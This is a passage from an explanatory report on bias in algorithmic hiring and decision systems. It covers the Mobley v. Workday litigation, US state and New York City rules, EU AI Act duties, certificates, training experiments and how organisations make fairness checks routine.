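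Giving up testing would be risky, because rejected applicants can still sue and the employer would not know what they might find. Outsiders will have less data in future, however. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that, on the day it rescinded the guidelines, the EEOC also voted to end the annual reports in which large companies break down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. The commission had used these figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

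### Mobley v. Workday

With federal agencies not actively involved, the most important American legal test of AI hiring is a private lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, and that every employer turned him down. One job matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

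Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software. Workday argued that it only sells software, so laws about employers do not apply to it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Earlier courts had treated third parties as agents when employers gave them work that employers traditionally do, such as hiring or running a pension scheme. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting candidates, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs.

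The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet software's maker takes no part in the decision. Neither does an email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also described a gap in liability that the agent theory fills. If a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and its customers do not know it does this, the customers have no intent to discriminate. Without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

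She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged at most that Workday knew about unequal effects. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claim is plausible. Mobley's record of rejections would be weak evidence at trial, because proving a disparity requires data on many applicants. If applicants of every group had a 3% chance of passing the first screening, about one in twenty would fail a hundred times in a row without any discrimination.

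#### The fight over evidence

That data has been hard to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling in which a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

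The judge also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday. The judge ordered Workday to produce its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools on its own applicants. These reports include the annual filings that the EEOC has voted to end.

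Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that defends employers, advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of counsel. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, and legal privilege may make some companies more willing to look for problems. But privilege also lets a vendor advertise that it tests while withholding the results from people who say the product harmed them. A buyer should therefore ask for a contractual right to the results and not rely on the vendor's assurance that tests exist.

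#### The June ruling and the November motions

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants outside California who were seeking jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also held that Workday's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether a customer is liable. This holding extends the theory of vendor liability beyond the 2024 order.

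She let one plaintiff argue that the tools use proxies for illness, such as gaps in employment. A claim of bias against Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that is true, it does not answer the argument about proxies, because a tool can discriminate without looking at a protected trait, as the health-risk algorithm did with race.

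The age claim is the largest part of the case so far. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a *collective action*, which people aged forty and over can join by opting in, and more than 15,000 have done so. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

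On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective. It also opposed a separate request to certify *class actions*, which could include millions of applicants without requiring them to sign up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened them. Two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

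The missing age data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Employers everywhere reject or ignore most applications, so both groups would show these outcomes even if the software had made rejection much more common for older people. A useful test would compare rejection rates by age with the features on and off.

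Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the members of the collective would have to pursue their claims one by one, and few people could afford the experts needed to analyse a hiring algorithm. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and a win for Workday on these motions would not settle that question.

### State laws

California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they make an employer's anti-bias testing, or failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute.

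Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but it probably changes less than that suggests, because federal law already held employers responsible for the results of hiring they delegated. The provision mainly spares applicants from having to rebut the AI defence, and they still have to prove discrimination.

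Colorado planned to go furthest but scaled back its law before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess each system's impact. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower act, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Instead, organisations must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision, explain an unfavourable outcome, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision.

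An explanation helps someone whose file contains a mistake, but it is much less useful for challenging disparate impact, because one person's explanation cannot show how the system treats a group. An older applicant may learn that the model rated her skills a poor match for the job, but not that its way of rating skills puts most people her age at a disadvantage. Colorado's general discrimination law still applies, but applicants will have to gather the evidence about group outcomes that the original act would have required deployers to produce.

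### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

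The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses, for groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Including combinations is a strength of the law, because separate checks by sex and by ethnicity can miss unfairness to Hispanic women, for example.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the sample median, then compares those shares. This can miss disparities in who is selected. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and 52% of one and 48% of the other score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 6%, and this includes 8% of the first group and 4% of the second, the ratio at the cut-off is 0.5.

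The published summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law leaves out still more:

- Age and disability, which are central to the Workday case.
- Any measure of error. The hiring screen's equal true-positive rates would not appear in the audit, nor would a gap between groups in how many qualified people a tool rejects.
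- A pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and carry on, though the figure might help an applicant sue under another law.
- The employer's own results, in some cases. Employers can share an audit based on pooled data from several of them, and opposite biases at different companies can then cancel out.

Many employers decide that the law does not cover them, so they never consider what to publish. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside other factors can conclude that its tool is exempt. But recruiters may defer to the score, as participants did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, so a tool that is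 officially one factor among several can decide most cases in practice.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The other employers may not have used such tools, may have decided that theirs were exempt, or may have put the documents where the investigators did not find them, so the missing documents do not prove that they broke the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

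The city had more power to investigate but made little use of it. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

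Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that an employer used a tool. According to Mills, penalties run up to $1,500 per violation and accumulate daily, which would matter to a small employer if they were enforced. A better law would require every large employer to state whether it uses such tools and, if it considers them exempt, explain why. Employers that failed to respond would then be in breach, and the city could check the reasons others gave.

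### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and run models, as well as what they publish. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who is entitled to public benefits. A developer can argue that one of these systems is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a CV-ranking tool could not fall outside the rules as easily as it can in New York.

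Most of the duties fall on the developer, and several match the sources of bias that Suresh and Guttag identified.

| Duty | What it requires | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat throughout the system's life | A harmful purpose or target |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; examine it for bias likely to cause discrimination and take steps against it | Missing groups, poor labels, unsuitable proxies |
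| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist over-reliance and overrule it | Undue deference to a score |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Changes in users, data or behaviour |

Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies, and private firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Breaching most of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

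The Act requires a developer to show that its system complies before selling it, a process called conformity assessment. It does not name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap between groups. This avoids the rigidity of a single ratio but lets a developer choose the measure on which its system looks best. How much good the Act's duties do will depend on the technical standards that explain them and on whether regulators ask why a developer chose one measure over another.

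None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Older discrimination law fills part of the gap. EU directives distinguish *direct discrimination*, which resembles disparate treatment, from *indirect discrimination*, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. This test is much stricter than the "rational, convenient, or helpful" standard proposed in Washington. A European applicant claiming direct discrimination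 also need not prove that the developer intended to discriminate.

### Article 4a and the use of sensitive data

Testing whether a model is biased against an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to that group. EU data protection law forbids processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception, but only for developers of high-risk systems. It did not cover a company that bought a hiring tool and wanted to check it for racial bias.

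The Digital Omnibus replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. It covers only the detection and correction of bias, and comes with safeguards carried over from the old provision:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use, secures the data and, where possible, replaces names with codes.
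- Only authorised people have access, and nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test, requiring only that the processing be "necessary". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of correcting bias but wanted to keep the standard of strict necessity and limit the wider permission to cases where bias could do serious harm. Legislators restored strict necessity in the final text. Digital rights groups worried more broadly that a duty to protect minorities would become a reason to build databases of them. This worry is plausible, since Dutch tax officials used nationality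 to pick out childcare-benefit claimants for fraud checks.

On the other hand, a ban on sensitive data makes discrimination harder to detect but doesn't prevent it, since a model can still rely on proxies. The safeguards protect reasonably well against leaks and re-use, but they don't help an organisation that never collected the data. Many applicants will decline to state their religion or ethnic origin to a company that is about to assess them.

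Article 4a is also not needed for some common bias checks. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories of data, so employers could already test for bias on those grounds under the ordinary data protection rules. Amsterdam's comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch welfare applicants did not depend on a provision like Article 4a, though a test by ethnic origin would have.

The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat bias tests, which an organisation has to do whenever the model changes. The organisation would have to either collect sensitive data again after deleting it or justify keeping it long enough for repeated tests. Article 4a permits this testing but does not require it, so a cautious legal department may decide that not testing is safest.

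## Training courses and certificates

Companies often prepare for duties like these by sending staff on courses and obtaining certificates. A *certificate* is a statement by an outside body that a person, an organisation or a product met a standard on a given date. Vendors use "AI certified" for all three, so a buyer needs to ask what the outside body examined.

### Certified people, organisations and products

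IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, offers a certificate for individuals called the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). According to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), candidates have three hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, some about case studies. The syllabus covers the principles of AI governance, relevant laws and standards, and the development, deployment and use of models. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study for the whole syllabus, so bias can take up only part of that time. To stay certified, holders must join IAPP or pay a maintenance fee and, according to the guide, earn 20 continuing education credits each year.

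IAPP states that the certificate confirms an understanding of how to identify and mitigate bias. In one sample question, candidates choose from five options the three things an organisation should track once a model is in use. Knowing what to monitor is useful, but no part of the exam involves testing a model, so a person could pass and still not notice that a model's target was badly chosen.

The main international standard for organisations is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors first read the organisation's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. They check, for example, that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, makes named staff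 responsible for those systems, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year, and covers only the parts of the organisation within its stated scope.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not show that a model is fair, because the standard sets no maximum gap in selection rates. The employer in the hiring example could be certified after recording its screen's gap, assessing the risk, and having a manager accept that risk in writing. The certificate is good evidence that somebody is responsible for a system and keeps records on it, and a buyer can ask to see those records.

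The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets the rules.

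Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception on that list. Their developers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a member state to assess products. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires, which often involves a notified body. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amended Act, explains that if a developer follows an official standard, its system will be presumed to comply.

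| | What it shows | How long it lasts | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | A person answered enough questions about AI governance correctly | As long as the holder pays the fee and earns the credits | Whether the person can find or fix bias in a real model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation has procedures for managing AI and follows them | Usually three years, with yearly audits | Whether any particular model is fair or safe |
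| EU conformity assessment | A system meets the Act's requirements, usually in the developer's own judgment | Until a substantial change; a notified body's certificate expires after four or five years at most | Whether an outsider would agree, in most cases, and how each deployer will use the system |

The rules for hiring tools take effect in December 2027. No outside body will have examined a tool that carries a CE mark under these rules, so the mark will not be a certificate in the sense used here, and an employer would be wrong to treat it as an independent finding of fairness. Regulators can inspect the tool later and fine the developer, which gives the developer a reason to be careful.

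### AI literacy in EU law

The AI Act also requires companies to address their staff's knowledge of AI, but summaries disagree about what companies must do, partly because the text has changed. Under the original Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, developers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty and have governments encourage training instead. Legislators kept a duty on companies but weakened it.

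According to DLA Piper, the final wording requires developers and deployers to take measures to support the development of sufficient AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They need not guarantee that each person reaches a specific level, and the Act does not require anyone to hold a certificate. They must take into account people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the setting in which they use the system, and the people it will affect. Recruiters who use a screening tool therefore need different training from staff who use a chatbot to tidy meeting notes. A company that gave everyone the same online course would find it hard to argue that it had considered the context.

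### The case for courses

Apart from legal compliance, the main reason to pay for a course on bias is the hope that it will lead to fairer models. That hope depends on five claims:

1. The people who build and choose models lack knowledge they need.
2. A course gives them that knowledge.
3. They apply it in their work.
4. Applying it makes the model fairer.
5. The organisation then puts the fairer model into use.

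Each claim may be plausible, but the course helps applicants or patients only if all five are true. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, about a third of courses would lead to a fairer model in use (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### What practitioners don't know

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. In more recent studies, most developers are aware of it, and many companies routinely test for it. However, more than 120 of the papers found that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise to do it well.

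Some of the mistakes described in the review involve fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate fairness measures and apply mitigation methods. The hiring screen fails measures based on selection rates but passes those based on equal opportunity, and practitioners often did not understand the difference between the two. Some tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. Others ran every measure without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

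Software that explains a model's predictions caused similar problems. In one reviewed experiment, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away the model's suspicious behaviour. A tool can make untrained people more confident without making them more accurate.

Engineers often lack training in presenting fairness test results to managers and compliance staff, and specialists in law, ethics and design struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can follow. Language models have made this communication harder, because a fair output is harder to define when a model can write almost anything about almost anyone.

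These findings are convincing evidence of what people don't know, but weaker evidence of the consequences. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. An interviewer can discover that an engineer confuses two measures but cannot show that the confusion made a model less fair. More than 120 papers also reported that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development, so ignorance is not the only explanation for poor practice.

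Many of the papers recommend university courses and company training, but their recommendations don't show that training works. Deng and colleagues also describe a growing body of work on learning on the job from mentors, colleagues and internal communities. Learning this way plausibly has an advantage over a general course, because an experienced colleague can look at the actual target and data and point out problems.

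### An experiment with 400 engineers

A randomised experiment provides much better evidence on whether teaching changes the models people build. For *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers each build a model that predicted people's mathematics test scores from facts on a job application. Each engineer then applied the model to about 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. About four fifths of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university and did the task as graded homework. The others were freelancers hired online.

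The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. Three groups had training data with a realistic flaw called representation bias. The people in the sample tended to fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, so the sample was unrepresentative of women. The engineers' models had to make predictions for a population that was not skewed in this way.

| What the engineers received | Result |
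|---|---|
| Skewed data | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative data | Less biased predictions |
| Skewed data and a short reminder about bias | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they varied less |
| Skewed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it, and the group did worse than those who got only the reminder |

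Better data made the most difference. About a third of its benefit came from the engineers with representative data working longer and responding more to incentives. An extra hour of work probably achieves more when the data is good. An employer with a limited budget might therefore consider paying for better data before paying for a course.

The reminder's effect is easy to misread, because a more accurate model isn't necessarily a less biased one. Statisticians divide a model's average squared error into three parts:

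average squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable error.

Here *bias* means how far predictions are off on average, and *variance* means how widely they scatter around that average. Suppose models underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Leaving out the unavoidable part, the mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error drops by 35% to 10² + 15² = 325, but the models still underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average. The experiment's registered plan, by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), named accuracy as the main outcome and proposed to use it to compare bias. If the later analysis had not separated bias from variance, the reminder could have seemed to reduce bias.

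The result for technical guidance is only weak evidence that knowledge can make a model fairer. The researchers could randomize only who received the paper. Engineers who understood it may have been more skilled or more motivated, and might have built less biased models anyway. A more reliable comparison is between everyone who received the guidance and those who received only a reminder, and it shows that the guidance made the models worse. Engineers who only half understood the advice may have made changes that hurt their models.

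Most engineers did not follow the advice, even though correcting the sample would have helped them earn higher grades or bonuses, which depended on accuracy in a representative population. Engineers at a company often lack this incentive. If the company takes its test data from the same skewed records as its training data, a model that corrects for the skew can score worse than one that doesn't.

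The experiment tested a short paper, but a course with exercises and feedback might persuade more people to apply what they read. The bootcamp participants had worked for only 1.2 years on average, although nearly a third had been software engineers at well-known companies. The task was a conventional prediction problem and didn't involve a language model. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary doesn't report how large the effects of the reminder or the guidance were, so an employer can't use it to compare their benefits with their costs.

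Some companies train staff to recognise their own prejudices instead of teaching technical methods. The experiment gives little evidence that this improves models. Engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test of how strongly they associate gender with careers did not build less biased models, and neither did women or engineers from minorities. Only about 5% of the engineers, around 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the study could easily have missed a difference for them. Men's models tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's model with a woman's improved accuracy. This suggests that a mixed team can help even if none of its members builds a fairer model alone.

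### From the classroom to the job

People often make little use of advice outside experiments too. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training modules. The data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients it had complied. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, during the project meetings.

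These observations come from one organisation and date from 2023, but they suggest that many engineers need a reason to think the instructions apply to them more than they need further instructions. Several still regarded their work as low-risk, despite years of headlines about policing and self-driving cars.

Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write short fictional stories about harm from the kind of system each practitioner worked on. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read more ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

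The trial found a large effect on attention but did not measure whether anyone's model improved. A longer list of harms may include unlikely ones, and invented stories could draw attention away from dull but common faults such as a poor proxy. Interest may also fade, as it did in earlier research cited in the paper, where games and prompts raised engagement only at first. Still, a course that begins with a failure in a system like the participants' own is likely to hold their attention better than one that begins with a list of principles.

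The most encouraging evidence that an exam can change behaviour comes from finance. In 2010 the qualification exam for US investment advisers replaced some of its material on rules and ethics with technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who had taken different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The exam seemed to affect what advisers considered acceptable, as well as which rules they knew. In an MIT Sloan press release, Sutherland suggests that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder.

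This finding makes it harder to dismiss exams such as the AIGP as mere paperwork. However, a financial adviser's misconduct is usually personal and deliberate, whereas a model can discriminate because of a target that a whole team considered sensible, as the health-risk algorithm did. An exam may discourage an engineer from hiding a bad test result, but the engineer still needs technical skill to get that result. No comparable study has tracked the conduct of people who hold an AI certificate.

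### Managers who hear that bias is inescapable

Courses can also influence managers, who decide whether to use the fairer models that engineers produce. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested how arguments about bias affect that decision. They recruited about 500 US adults with management experience online and gave each of them two imaginary cases. In one, a technology company was considering recruitment software, and 71% of the people the software recommended for technical jobs were men. In the other, a bank was considering lending software that charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest rates. Both cases drew on earlier research in which the existing process had larger disparities than the algorithm.

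Before the second case, a third of the managers read an opinion article arguing that bias in AI is inescapable, a third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace, and the rest read nothing. The first article lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the software by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a manager from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. The effect persisted when the managers imagined that engineers had spent six more months on the problem.

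The claim in the paper's abstract that such arguments lead managers to "abandon AI" overstates the result. In the tables of the *Online Appendix for "The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism"*, the article's effect was not statistically significant when managers had to choose between the software and the existing process. The article made managers less enthusiastic, but the study can't show that it reversed many decisions. The cases were also imaginary, so nobody's job or loan depended on the answers.

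A companion experiment, also with about 500 people, showed that managers respond to signs of expertise. They read an expert's report for or against the software. Some got a version that came from a physicist instead of a sociologist and repeated its points in mathematical notation. This version added no new arguments but made the critical report more persuasive, lowering support for adoption by 0.21 standard deviations in the forced choice. The paper's text describes a gain of 0.27 for the favourable report, but in the tables that figure is the difference between the two effects. The favourable report gained only about 0.06, which is not statistically significant. A certificate might impress managers in the same way, whatever the outside body had examined, though the experiment did not test this.

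Showing some managers the disparities in the existing process alongside those of the software was a simpler change, and it produced the most useful result for course designers. It raised recommendations to adopt the software by 0.65 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the article on inescapable bias. Amsterdam had figures on disparities in its welfare caseworkers' decisions.

Managers who read that bias is inescapable also tended to rate a lawsuit or bad publicity as more likely, although the evidence for this was borderline. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so a company that goes back to them may reduce its risk of being sued without reducing discrimination. A course that covers only the faults of algorithms could encourage managers to do this. To judge a model fairly, managers also need to know how the people it would replace treat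 the same applicants.

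## Making checks a routine part of an organisation

A course teaches individuals, who may leave. If a fifth of a company's staff leave each year, a bias test that depends on one keen engineer has about an even chance of lasting three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a tight deadline could end it sooner. For a check to happen every time, whoever holds the job, it has to be part of how the organisation buys, releases and changes its systems. Such a check needs six elements.

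| Element | For the hiring screen | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| An event that triggers the check | Signing a contract for the screen | Staff run the test when they have time |
| An owner | The head of recruitment | Each team assumes another is responsible |
| A test with a threshold | A paired test with a largest acceptable gap | People can explain away any result |
| Someone able to stop release | The director of human resources | The test produces a warning and the launch goes ahead |
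| A record | The data, version, results and reasons for the decision | A successor can't repeat the test |
| A review when the system changes | A new test after each vendor update | January's approval covers a different model by June |

Many organisations have something that looks like such a check but lacks several of these elements. A principle states an aim but includes no test. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, give the example of a rule that a loan system must treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background, which leaves developers unsure what to measure. A checklist often has no trigger, so a team can fill it in after the launch. A committee can examine a model thoroughly but have no power to stop the company from releasing it.

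### From advocates to set procedures

Companies have made some progress towards making checks routine. Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review covers 161 peer-reviewed studies dating from 2019 to August 2025. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

In the early studies, fairness testing usually depended on individual advocates. Some developers found bias by chance or raised it in "water cooler conversations", and some employers told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular test procedures, internal audits and jobs such as AI ethics specialist. A few companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

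Most of the reviewed papers report that fairness work gets lower priority than product development. Boufaied and colleagues found the same in 26 interviews about projects across 23 countries, where fairness often came after model performance, deadlines and missing features. Product teams tend to set the timetable and budget, so the people testing for bias get whatever time is left and test superficially.

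Many companies also have too few people to do this work. Managers assign engineers to build models first, and the designers and policy specialists who work on fairness often have insecure jobs. Those who remain take on tasks outside their roles, which contributes to burnout. The problem is worse at start-ups, because a company that may run out of money in six months has little time for anything that doesn't help it survive.

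A team short of time can fill in a form much faster than it can investigate a model, so a check turns into box-ticking. One developer told Nahar and colleagues that she would use her organisation's assessment templates only if they were mandatory. But requiring a form doesn't make people think about it. Deng and colleagues point to Edelman's research on how US companies responded to discrimination law. The companies set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of employees had not changed.

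Most fairness software examines a finished model's predictions, and little of it helps a team choose a target, explore the data or manage the people who label the data. A company could use such software, follow its own procedure fully and still approve a model like the health-risk algorithm, whose flaw was its choice of target.

Only two of the reviewed studies are controlled experiments, so together the studies provide very little evidence about which arrangements reduce harm. Most also concern conventional prediction models, and their findings may not apply to companies that build on someone else's language model. Without better evidence, the case for any particular instrument depends mainly on whether it could catch a known kind of fault and whether people use it.

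### Knowing which systems exist

To know which systems it has to check, an organisation needs an *inventory* that lists every system in use, with its purpose, owner, supplier and latest test. Compiling one can be difficult. New York City, which requires private employers to commission audits of their hiring tools, hasn't managed to do it for its own agencies.

State auditors examined the New York City government's use of AI in 2023 and made three recommendations. In a follow-up report on 27 August 2026, they found that the city had only partly carried out each one, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no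 formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but agencies still disagree about what counts as AI, and one that doesn't think of its software as AI won't report it. New York State has a similar problem. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies publicly reported using AI in ways that could directly affect the public. Some of the others may have nothing to report, but self-reporting can't distinguish them from agencies that overlooked something. An organisation could compare its inventory with its software invoices, which don't depend on anyone's definition of AI.

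The city also had to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and set up a process for complaints. By early September it had budgeted for six posts but, according to Route Fifty, had announced nothing further about the office's work.

### Impact assessments and documentation

An *impact assessment* is a document, written before a system is used, that describes whom the system could affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Its main advantage is that it lets the organisation find problems early. For example, asking "What does the model predict, and is that what we care about?" can reveal a bad target before anyone has spent money on training a model.

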